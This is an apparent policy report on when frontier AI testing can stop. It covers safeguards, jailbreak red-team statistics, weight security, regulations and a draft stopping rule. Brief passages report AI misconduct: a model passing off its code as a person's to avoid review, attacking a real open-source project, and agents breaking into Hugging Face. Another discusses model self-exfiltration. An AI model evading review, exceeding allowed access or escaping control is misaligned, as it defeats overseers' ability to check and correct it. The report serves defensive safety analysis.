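| Probability of danger | Best action without more information | Value of learning whether safeguards work | Value of learning whether the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Strong safeguards | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | Hold back | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | Hold back | 8 | 3 |

The two values are equal when the probability of danger is 70%. Above that, the developer should move its testers from measuring the model to attacking the safeguards.

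At 20%, learning whether the model is dangerous is worth 10 units, compared with 4 in the original example, where the developer trusted its safeguards. Doubt about the safeguards makes a capability test more valuable here because an alarming result could lead the developer to hold the model back. A developer that stops testing because it has strong safeguards therefore needs good evidence that they work.

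All these values are based on perfect information, which no red team can provide. They are also based on a single safeguard that either works or doesn't, whereas developers combine several that protect against different things.

| Measure | Mainly protects against | How it can fail | Can the developer change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Users who ask for dangerous help | Attackers find a way past them | Yes, by retraining or loosening them |
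| Routing to a weaker model | The extra danger that a new model adds | The filter misses a request, or the weaker model is dangerous too | Yes |
| Limited access | Attackers among the general public | A trusted user misuses the model or loses control of an account | Yes, by admitting or removing users |
| Monitoring | Repeated or slow misuse | The developer notices too late or can't see the activity | Yes |
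| Rollback | More harm from a known problem | The worst harm has already happened | Yes, by restoring the model |
| Weight security | Theft of the model | An insider or a government gets through | The controls can change, but a theft is permanent |
| Preparedness in society | Harm from any model, including a rival's | Defences come too late, or nobody pays for them | Rarely necessary |

### Classifiers

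Developers have published more test results for classifiers than for most other safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and acceptable content, and used it to generate training examples. They trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers as it wrote them. If a new threat appears, they can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers. This version refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing needed by 23%.

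Cunningham and colleagues then looked for better designs. In each trial, red-teamers tried to find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that would produce detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

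| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The second design looks about twice as strong as the first, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure. If the designs were equally strong and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the second would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The effort needed to break each design also suggests that the second is stronger. Four attacks on the first design got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail or better, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the second design did so, and it took 100 hours.

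The final design uses a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model works. It flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the second design. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that reliably got highly detailed answers to all eight questions.

By the rule of three, 1,700 hours without a success is compatible with one success every 570 hours or so. Ten equally skilled attackers working 40-hour weeks would put in 570 hours in about a week and a half, and more skilled attackers might need less time. The third design's bounty programme also produced no jailbreak that drew nearly full detail on every question. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks, which work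 on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

A successful jailbreak can leave the model less capable than it normally is. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The third scenario in the example is therefore pessimistic, because it assumes that failed safeguards are no better than none. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

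Classifiers leave some dangers uncovered by design. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections to stop long series of answers that would help someone through a whole weapons project, not to block every individual fact or narrow jailbreak. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests also does little about a model that misbehaves during a harmless task. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists a case in which the model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

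### Routing requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. When its filters detect a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they usually pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A user whose harmless request sets off the filter may still get a useful answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused, and the developer can set its filters more cautiously.

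For hacking requests, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a classifier, which decides together with the probe whether to block it. On a test of writing exploits for browser software, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 of the 300 allowed turns, so the model might do some useful work for an attacker before a weaker one takes over. The attempts were also ordinary test runs, and a real attacker would try to make the requests look harmless.

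The protection also depends on how much weaker the second model is. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic's own tests, with safeguards off, support this for some tasks and not for others:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
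| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Routing would deny an attacker most of the new model's advantage in the first task but very little of it in the second. It limits the danger Fable 5 adds to what was already available, but it doesn't make the older model safe. Anthropic sends these requests to its most recent Opus model, so if that model improves, routed requests will get more capable answers and Anthropic would need to test the arrangement again.

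Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both new models because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

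Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. It considers a jailbreak minor if it gets only these requests through, and most serious if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. By that standard, the Amazon method was a minor jailbreak. The filter missed something it should have blocked, but the attacker gained nothing that weaker models couldn't provide, so this was not the third scenario in the example.

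The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* warned that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose national security risks serious enough to prompt government action. The available tests suggest that jailbreaking them isn't easy. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quoted Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red teams hadn't found one either. By the rule of three, the bounty result alone would be compatible with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak every 330 hours.

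In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies to a single known technique, so it can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards stop new ones.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal has four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Such a scale could help a developer estimate the loss when a safeguard fails, instead of treating every failure as equally bad.

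### Limited access

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software. These organisations belong to Project Glasswing, which had already used an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to admit more users later. Such staged access gives defenders the full model while keeping it from most would-be attackers.

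Limited access can be a robust strategy even when it isn't the best option in any scenario. Suppose it loses 20 units if the model is safe, because most users miss out, 25 if the model is dangerous but the developer's controls work, and 35 if the controls fail and some harm gets through. Its regrets are then 20, 10 and 5, so its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for holding back. It also has a lower expected loss than holding back unless the model is more than 67% likely to be dangerous and the controls are more likely than not to fail. At a 20% probability of danger and a 50% chance that the controls fail, it would lose 22 on average, compared with 16 for strong safeguards, because most users would miss out on a model that is probably safe.

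Vetting can still stop an attacker who has learned to disguise requests from a filter, because the attacker also needs an account. But someone could steal a partner's account, or a vetted employee could misuse one. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in Anthropic's system card, judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them. Someone with a single stolen account could therefore do real damage.

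Vetting users doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes or misbehaviour. When Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project in July, its users were government safety testers.

### Monitoring and rollback

A filter has to work while the user waits. Monitoring software that reviews conversations afterwards can use more computing power and be more accurate, but by then the user already has the answer. Monitoring therefore works best against harm that takes repeated or prolonged use. Anthropic thinks most of the help AI could give weapons makers would take that kind of use, since their projects are long and often go wrong.

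Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer acts on what it finds. In 2025, Anthropic planned to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious it was. The company uses a language model to write many variations of the attack, then trains the classifier on them. This helps most against similar attacks. The company also pays specialists to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. A response within days to weeks may be fast enough to interrupt a long biological project, but would be too slow to stop a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

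Developers need records to monitor use, but customers may object to having their records kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic requires all traffic for these models to be kept for 30 days, and noted that governments might also see records kept for safety. Even with these records, a developer sees less of what happens inside other organisations than inside its own. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a "weak" protection against Mythos 5 undermining research at another AI company or decisions in a major government. It still thought those organisations would be fairly likely to notice, because the model's written reasoning or clumsy actions would reveal what it was doing.

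If monitoring reveals a serious problem, a developer that hosts the model can withdraw it. The US restrictions of 12 June covered access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later. The episode showed that rollback is practical even for a very popular kind of product, but that it can also cut off legitimate users. The Glasswing defenders, for example, lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

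Withdrawing a model after release prevents further use but can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. It therefore helps much more against harms that build up gradually than against a single catastrophe.

Developers can also loosen a safeguard after release. In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology. Starting with strict filters and loosening them later let the company release the model early without permanently blocking as many harmless requests.

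### Weight security

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or limits on access. If the weights are stolen, most of the other safeguards therefore fail together.

One of the defences Anthropic introduced with ASL-3 limits the rate of outgoing data, which makes model weights slow to steal because the file is so large. If the weights filled a hypothetical terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them over the network, giving security staff time to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, the theft would take less than three hours. In 2025 Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them over time.

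Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to do more about sophisticated insiders. A limit on network traffic would not stop an insider who carried the weights out on a drive.

Outsiders have very little evidence about how well weight security works. A developer can publish how many hours a red team spent attacking its classifiers, but publishing the weak points in its network would help thieves. The chance of theft may be the hardest part of *q* to estimate.

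### Layers that share a weakness

Anthropic describes its combination of imperfect safeguards as "defense in depth". If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. More get through if an attack that beats one layer is more likely to beat the others.

Suppose instead that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10%, the remaining attacks must beat each layer about 5.3% of the time. The chance of getting through all three is then:

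0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

About 50 attacks in 1,000 now succeed instead of one, although each layer looks as good as before when testers examine it alone. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but one without it, such as a check on who the user is, would cut successful attacks to about 5 in 1,000 if it also stopped 90% of attacks.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) warns that safety failures in products built on the same AI model may be correlated, and that models with similar designs may be vulnerable to the same attack. The paper makes a general argument and does not measure how often real safeguards fail together. But a classifier and the model it guards may misunderstand the same disguised request if they are related. In Cunningham and colleagues' trials, Anthropic adapted classifiers from its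 small Claude Haiku models to guard larger Claude models.

The trials also provide some evidence that the safeguards fail independently. The probe, which reads the model's internal activity, seemed to pick up different signals from the separate classifier, so the two together could be stronger than either alone. A developer can check this by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If each layer misses 10 attacks out of 100 and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past both. If eight get past both, the second layer adds little, because it stops only two of the 10 attacks the first missed.

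Adding a second component in sequence also doesn't always add a layer of defence. When a classifier that uses little computing passes suspicious cases to a better one, the second doesn't check what the first lets through, so an attack succeeds if it gets past either one. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, the pair would miss almost 10%. The second stage is there to save computing and reduce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by making the first stage very sensitive, so that it sent about 10% of all traffic to the second.

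An extra safeguard can add more protection if it would fail for a different reason than the existing ones. A stricter filter, another filter from the same family and a monitor trained on the same examples may all miss the same attack. Vetting users, limiting what an agent can do and repairing vulnerable software don't depend on recognising dangerous text.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these measures. It can't see how people use their copies, withdraw those copies or reroute risky requests. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that users can cheaply remove some models' safeguards, especially when the weights are open. Removing the dangerous ability from the model itself would be better, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues considered this technically hard to achieve and thought it might also damage useful abilities.

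In the example, *q* is close to 1 if the safeguards can be removed. Publishing with strong safeguards would then lose 105 units if the model were dangerous, slightly more than publishing with light ones. If the only options were to publish or hold back, the developer should publish only when the probability of danger was below 30%.

A developer can also keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers. At a 20% probability of danger, with safeguards that work on those servers, this loses 7 units, while publishing the weights with light safeguards loses 20. Open weights would have to bring at least 13 units of extra benefit to make up the difference. The example leaves out some of their benefits, such as independent research and freedom from reliance on one company. These could easily outweigh the extra risk for a model that is very probably safe, since publishing with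 light safeguards loses only 1 unit at a 1% probability of danger.

The developer can't undo publication, so it can keep both hosting and publishing open as options only by hosting the model first. A company can also expand a small group of trusted users much more easily than it can shrink a large group.

Withholding a model's weights prevents less harm if a rival has already published an equally capable model. The developer should then count only the additional harm its own release would cause. It should use this argument carefully, because every company can use it to justify following the least cautious one.

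### Preparedness in society

Only measures outside the AI companies also help when a dangerous model becomes available through theft, a rival company or an open release. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that society needs many kinds of defence besides training models to behave well, and call resilience the most neglected.

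Some of these defences use AI. Shah and colleagues suggest using it to patch critical infrastructure software quickly, so that attackers do less harm even if they have a dangerous model. Project Glasswing is partly an attempt to do this. Patching is worthwhile whatever happens, because once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, no model can use that flaw against them.

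Preparedness would also make the release decision easier, because the developer could be much more wrong about its safeguards and still make the right choice. In the example, harm to outsiders was 100 units without effective safeguards. With them, it was 10 units of a total loss of 15. Suppose preparedness halves the harm to outsiders in both cases. With strong safeguards, the developer now loses 10 on a dangerous model if they work and 55 if they fail. At a 90% probability of danger, strong safeguards are better than holding back as long as their chance of failing is below 51%, compared with 20% before.

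Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Slow organisational change could also delay the defences. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system may also take years to replace its vulnerable computers, while an attacker can start using a new model without anyone's approval. Preparedness is therefore a poor reason to release a dangerous model now, unless the defences already exist.

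*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many existing approaches to AI risk focused on finding harmful capabilities and changing how developers build and release models. It proposed that society repeatedly work through a three-step cycle of adaptation, and argued that getting better at this cycle would build resilience.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same imbalance in AI companies' policies, which cover preventing harm in detail but include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Such plans are needed even if prevention is very reliable. If safeguards had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent, serious attempts to cause harm, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

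Mengesha argues that everyone benefits from preparedness but a few organisations have to pay for it, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate experiments where players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the exact threshold for disaster. AI companies and governments are in a similar position when they can't tell from tests how close a model is to being dangerous.

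Mengesha proposes a public registry to deal with part of the problem. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if their own trigger occurred and they failed to act.

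The registry is only a proposal, and filing a plan doesn't prove that an organisation can carry it out. But it would be a small burden compared with a long release delay, and participants wouldn't have to agree on how likely each emergency is. A cloud provider could discover in a drill that its plan depended on a company that planned to shut down its own systems first.

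## What do laws and official codes say about how much testing is enough?

Companies still make most release decisions under policies they wrote themselves, but governments in Europe and the United States have begun to set rules on testing. Under such rules, testing can end after a fixed period, when the evidence meets a standard, or when a regulator gives permission. The European Union relies mainly on a standard of evidence, which each developer largely defines.

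### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

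The chapter's Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, calls a period of at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". That is four weeks, longer than outside testers have usually had. But the Code links this appendix to the resources a developer gives its own evaluation teams, so the figure mainly guides internal testing. AEF-1, another 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems.

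A developer can't simply stop after 20 days. Before it puts a model on the market, it has to go through these steps:

1. It lists the large-scale risks the model might pose. Every list has to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over the model, major cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
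3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It can't release the model until it finds them acceptable.

The developer writes its own criteria for step 3. For the four risks on every list, it has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin in case elicitation was weak, the model improves after the assessment, or attackers get past the safeguards.

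The margin gives developers a reason to improve a poor test. Suppose a developer treats the risk as acceptable below a score of 100, and its model scores 80. If weak elicitation might have lowered the score by 30 points, the true score could be 110, and the model would fail. If a better test showed that stronger elicitation could add at most 10 points, the model would pass. The developer could instead keep the poor test and add safeguards until the risk was acceptable. However, the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a developer in a hurry could choose a small one.

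The developer has to send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Code, by the day of release, but the Office does not approve the model beforehand. If the developer provides an interim report, it can send the full version up to 15 business days late. The report has to justify the decision to release the model, explain whether outside evaluators influenced that decision, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions could work like the signposts in the Thames plan.

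### Similar models and duties after release

The Code requires less of developers whose models are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists comparable benchmark performance as part of the test for similarity. A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to get an outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report.

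This saves effort where another test is least likely to change anything. But a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's assessment. And if the benchmarks are saturated, two models can have the same score and very different abilities.

Other developers have to keep gathering evidence after release, which can come from user feedback, bug bounties, and searches of public forums and known malware. They also have to give some outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If an evaluator finds a problem, the developer can normally delay publication of the finding by no more than 30 business days.

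The developer must update its report when something materially undermines its reasons for the release, such as a serious incident or a better way of testing. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, qualifies as similarly safe, or will have a more capable successor within a month.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so they would not have shortened the week that OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face breach.

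### The American executive order

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to use classified benchmarks to assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

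The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could follow the order and give the government much less time. The period also ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The length was a political compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

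Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the result is a licensing system. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

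Two events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default but called it the best way to reach wider access.

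The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 case to show that the government was applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and adds that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it.

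The order itself creates no licence, and the government restricted Anthropic's models under a separate power, export controls. But a developer that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market has good reason to get the government's agreement before launching. In one respect this is worse for the developer than an ordinary licence, whose criteria an applicant can usually read. Outsiders don't know what test result, if any, would satisfy the government, so the developer can't work out which further test would help.

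In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

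### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

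Neither law sets a minimum testing period or requires a regulator to approve a release. Each developer decides how much testing is enough, but it must do so publicly and can face penalties for breaking the rules. The laws' effect will depend partly on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

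Three federal proposals would give the government a larger role, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would give the regulator these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
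- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Waiting before internal use

Most of these rules focus on release, but a model can do harm earlier if its developer uses it internally or someone steals it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore called for earlier evaluations and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training. The European Code requires developers to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, but it doesn't require the full assessment until the model is about to go on the market.

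The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public releases unless companies also delay development and internal use. If they delay only the release, a company could keep using its best model to build a better one while the public has only an older one.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum wait before internal use. During training, the developer would regularly save checkpoints (copies of the model at a particular stage) and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a set number of calendar days after sending the hash, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers would start the wait at 10 days and might raise it to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those that arise over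 long tasks or among groups of agents, take longer to find.

The developer could continue training during the wait. Wang considered also blocking the next round of training, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

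The rule would still require judgement. It would cover a family of models once one of its checkpoints was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete the wait. Someone would have to measure that difference, and a developer that wanted to avoid the wait would have a reason to underestimate the new model's capabilities. Wang proposes a penalty for developers that wrongly claim an exemption but does not specify its size.

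A waiting period that allows safety testing can't prevent accidents during the tests. It might not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the developer would still need good containment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

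The effect on the pace of research could be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds these waits to an existing forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. These figures depend on one forecasting model and measure only the delay. A wait could still be worthwhile if testers used it to find a serious fault before the company relied on the new AI model.

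Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require at least 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to build its successor. Many more people would then look for faults than any company could employ. But a company that had found its model unsafe, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would have to either keep the model out of its research or release it anyway. Public use is also a dangerous way to learn about rare catastrophes, an objection that also applies to the earlier argument for faster adoption.

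### Time, evidence and permission

| Rule or proposal | What lets the developer proceed | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Code | Risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days of government access | Disputed | Voluntary on paper |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer follows and publishes its own procedures | The developer | Signed into law |
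| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A federal regulator | Not law |
| Wang's proposal | A fixed number of days has passed | Lawmakers set the period | Proposal |

A fixed testing period is easy to check and hard to dispute. It also gives testers time that a company under commercial pressure might refuse them. Apollo Research, which could not finish its experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, might have reached a conclusion if the law had required a 60-day wait. But a developer could spend the time on saturated tests and learn nothing.

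A fixed period can also be too long for some developers or too short for others, because they differ in how much they stand to learn from testing. In the invented release example, a delay of 20 business days would cancel out the whole value of a perfect test for a developer that trusted its safeguards. The same test would be worth two and a half times as much to a developer that thought its safeguards were as likely to fail as to work, so the delay could be well worth it.

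A standard of evidence can treat these cases differently, but tests must be able to meet it. If a regulator demanded proof that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. The European Code avoids this problem by letting developers count safeguards when assessing whether a risk is acceptable.

Its greater weakness is that developers interpret their own evidence. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 was too coarse to settle the question, yet a developer might cite a result like that as justification. Someone outside the company needs the skill and time to challenge it. The experts who led drafting of the European chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, partly because it would need far more technical specialists.

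A regulator with the power to decide when testing is enough can consider harm to outsiders that the company might ignore. It can also be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster but might never notice the benefits lost to a delay. The restrictions on Fable 5 followed a jailbreak that gave attackers little they couldn't get from weaker models, which shows that a government can act quickly on weak evidence.

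Neither the Code's ten commitments nor Wang's proposal requires a developer to work out whether another test could change its decision, and the published accounts of the executive order and the state laws describe no such step. The Code comes closest when it lets developers reuse assessments that are still appropriate and use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out a risk. But it still requires state-of-the-art evaluations before release, even from a developer that has already installed its strongest safeguards and would keep them whatever the tests showed.

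## What stopping rule could a developer or regulator write down?

No developer or regulator appears to have published a rule for ending tests once their results could no longer change the release decision. The draft rule below is a new application of value-of-information analysis, regret and signposts, and nobody has tried it on a real release.

### The rule

1. Name the decision, the date it is due and every available action, including limited access and holding the model back.
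2. Before any results arrive, agree on the loss from each action, the range of credible probabilities for each danger, and the scores that would count as crossing a threshold.
3. List every test that could still be useful, including attacks on the safeguards and plans that combine several tests. Beside each possible result, write the action it would lead to. Treat safeguards as equally likely to work or fail until someone outside the team that built them has attacked them.
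4. Strike out any test whose results would all lead to the same action. Strike out any test that costs more than it is worth at every probability in the agreed range, counting money, delay and possible harm to outsiders.
5. Run the remaining test with the highest value after costs, update the probabilities and return to step 3.
6. When the list is empty, stop testing. Take the action that is best at the highest probability of danger still in the range, even if that means holding the model back.
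7. Name the signposts that would reopen the decision, who will watch for them, and how fast the company will respond.

Step 2 comes early because people argue about thresholds differently once they know the model's score. Gekker and colleagues think it is crucial to agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, and that disputes do far more damage at the final assessment than during design. They also warn that decision-makers usually learn little from a large number of low-quality evaluations, so a long list in step 3 doesn't show that testing was thorough.

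Step 6 is less strict than minimax regret, which might never allow a release. The developer still weighs each scenario by its probability, but uses the most worrying probability that the evidence leaves open. This gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the range of possible probabilities.

### A run on a hypothetical model

Suppose a company has finished a model that might help novices make a biological weapon. It will run the model on its own servers. The losses below are invented and use the same scale as the earlier release example, with a week of delay again counted as a loss of 1 unit. Limited access to a dangerous model means a loss of 27 units, assuming a 20% chance that the controls on users fail.

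| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous and filters work | Loss if dangerous and filters fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong safeguards | 5 | 15 | 105 |
| Limited access | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The company's reviewers give estimates from 25% to 40% for the probability that the model is dangerous. Nobody has attacked the new filters yet, so they count as 50% likely to fail. Strong safeguards have the lowest expected loss at the 25% estimate (18.8 units), while limited access has the lowest at 40% (22.8 units). If the company had to decide today, it would therefore choose limited access.

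Three tests remain. The first is a rerun of a biology quiz that the model has already saturated. The second is a two-week attack on the filters by an outside red team, which would find a serious hole in 90% of weak filters and wrongly report a hole in 10% of sound ones. The third is an eight-week laboratory trial with novices, which would flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| Test | What the results would lead to | Cost | Value | Verdict |
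|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz rerun | Limited access, whatever the score | 0.1 | 0 | Strike out |
| Attack on the filters | Strong safeguards if there is no serious hole, limited access if there is | 2 | 3.0 to 5.6 | Run |
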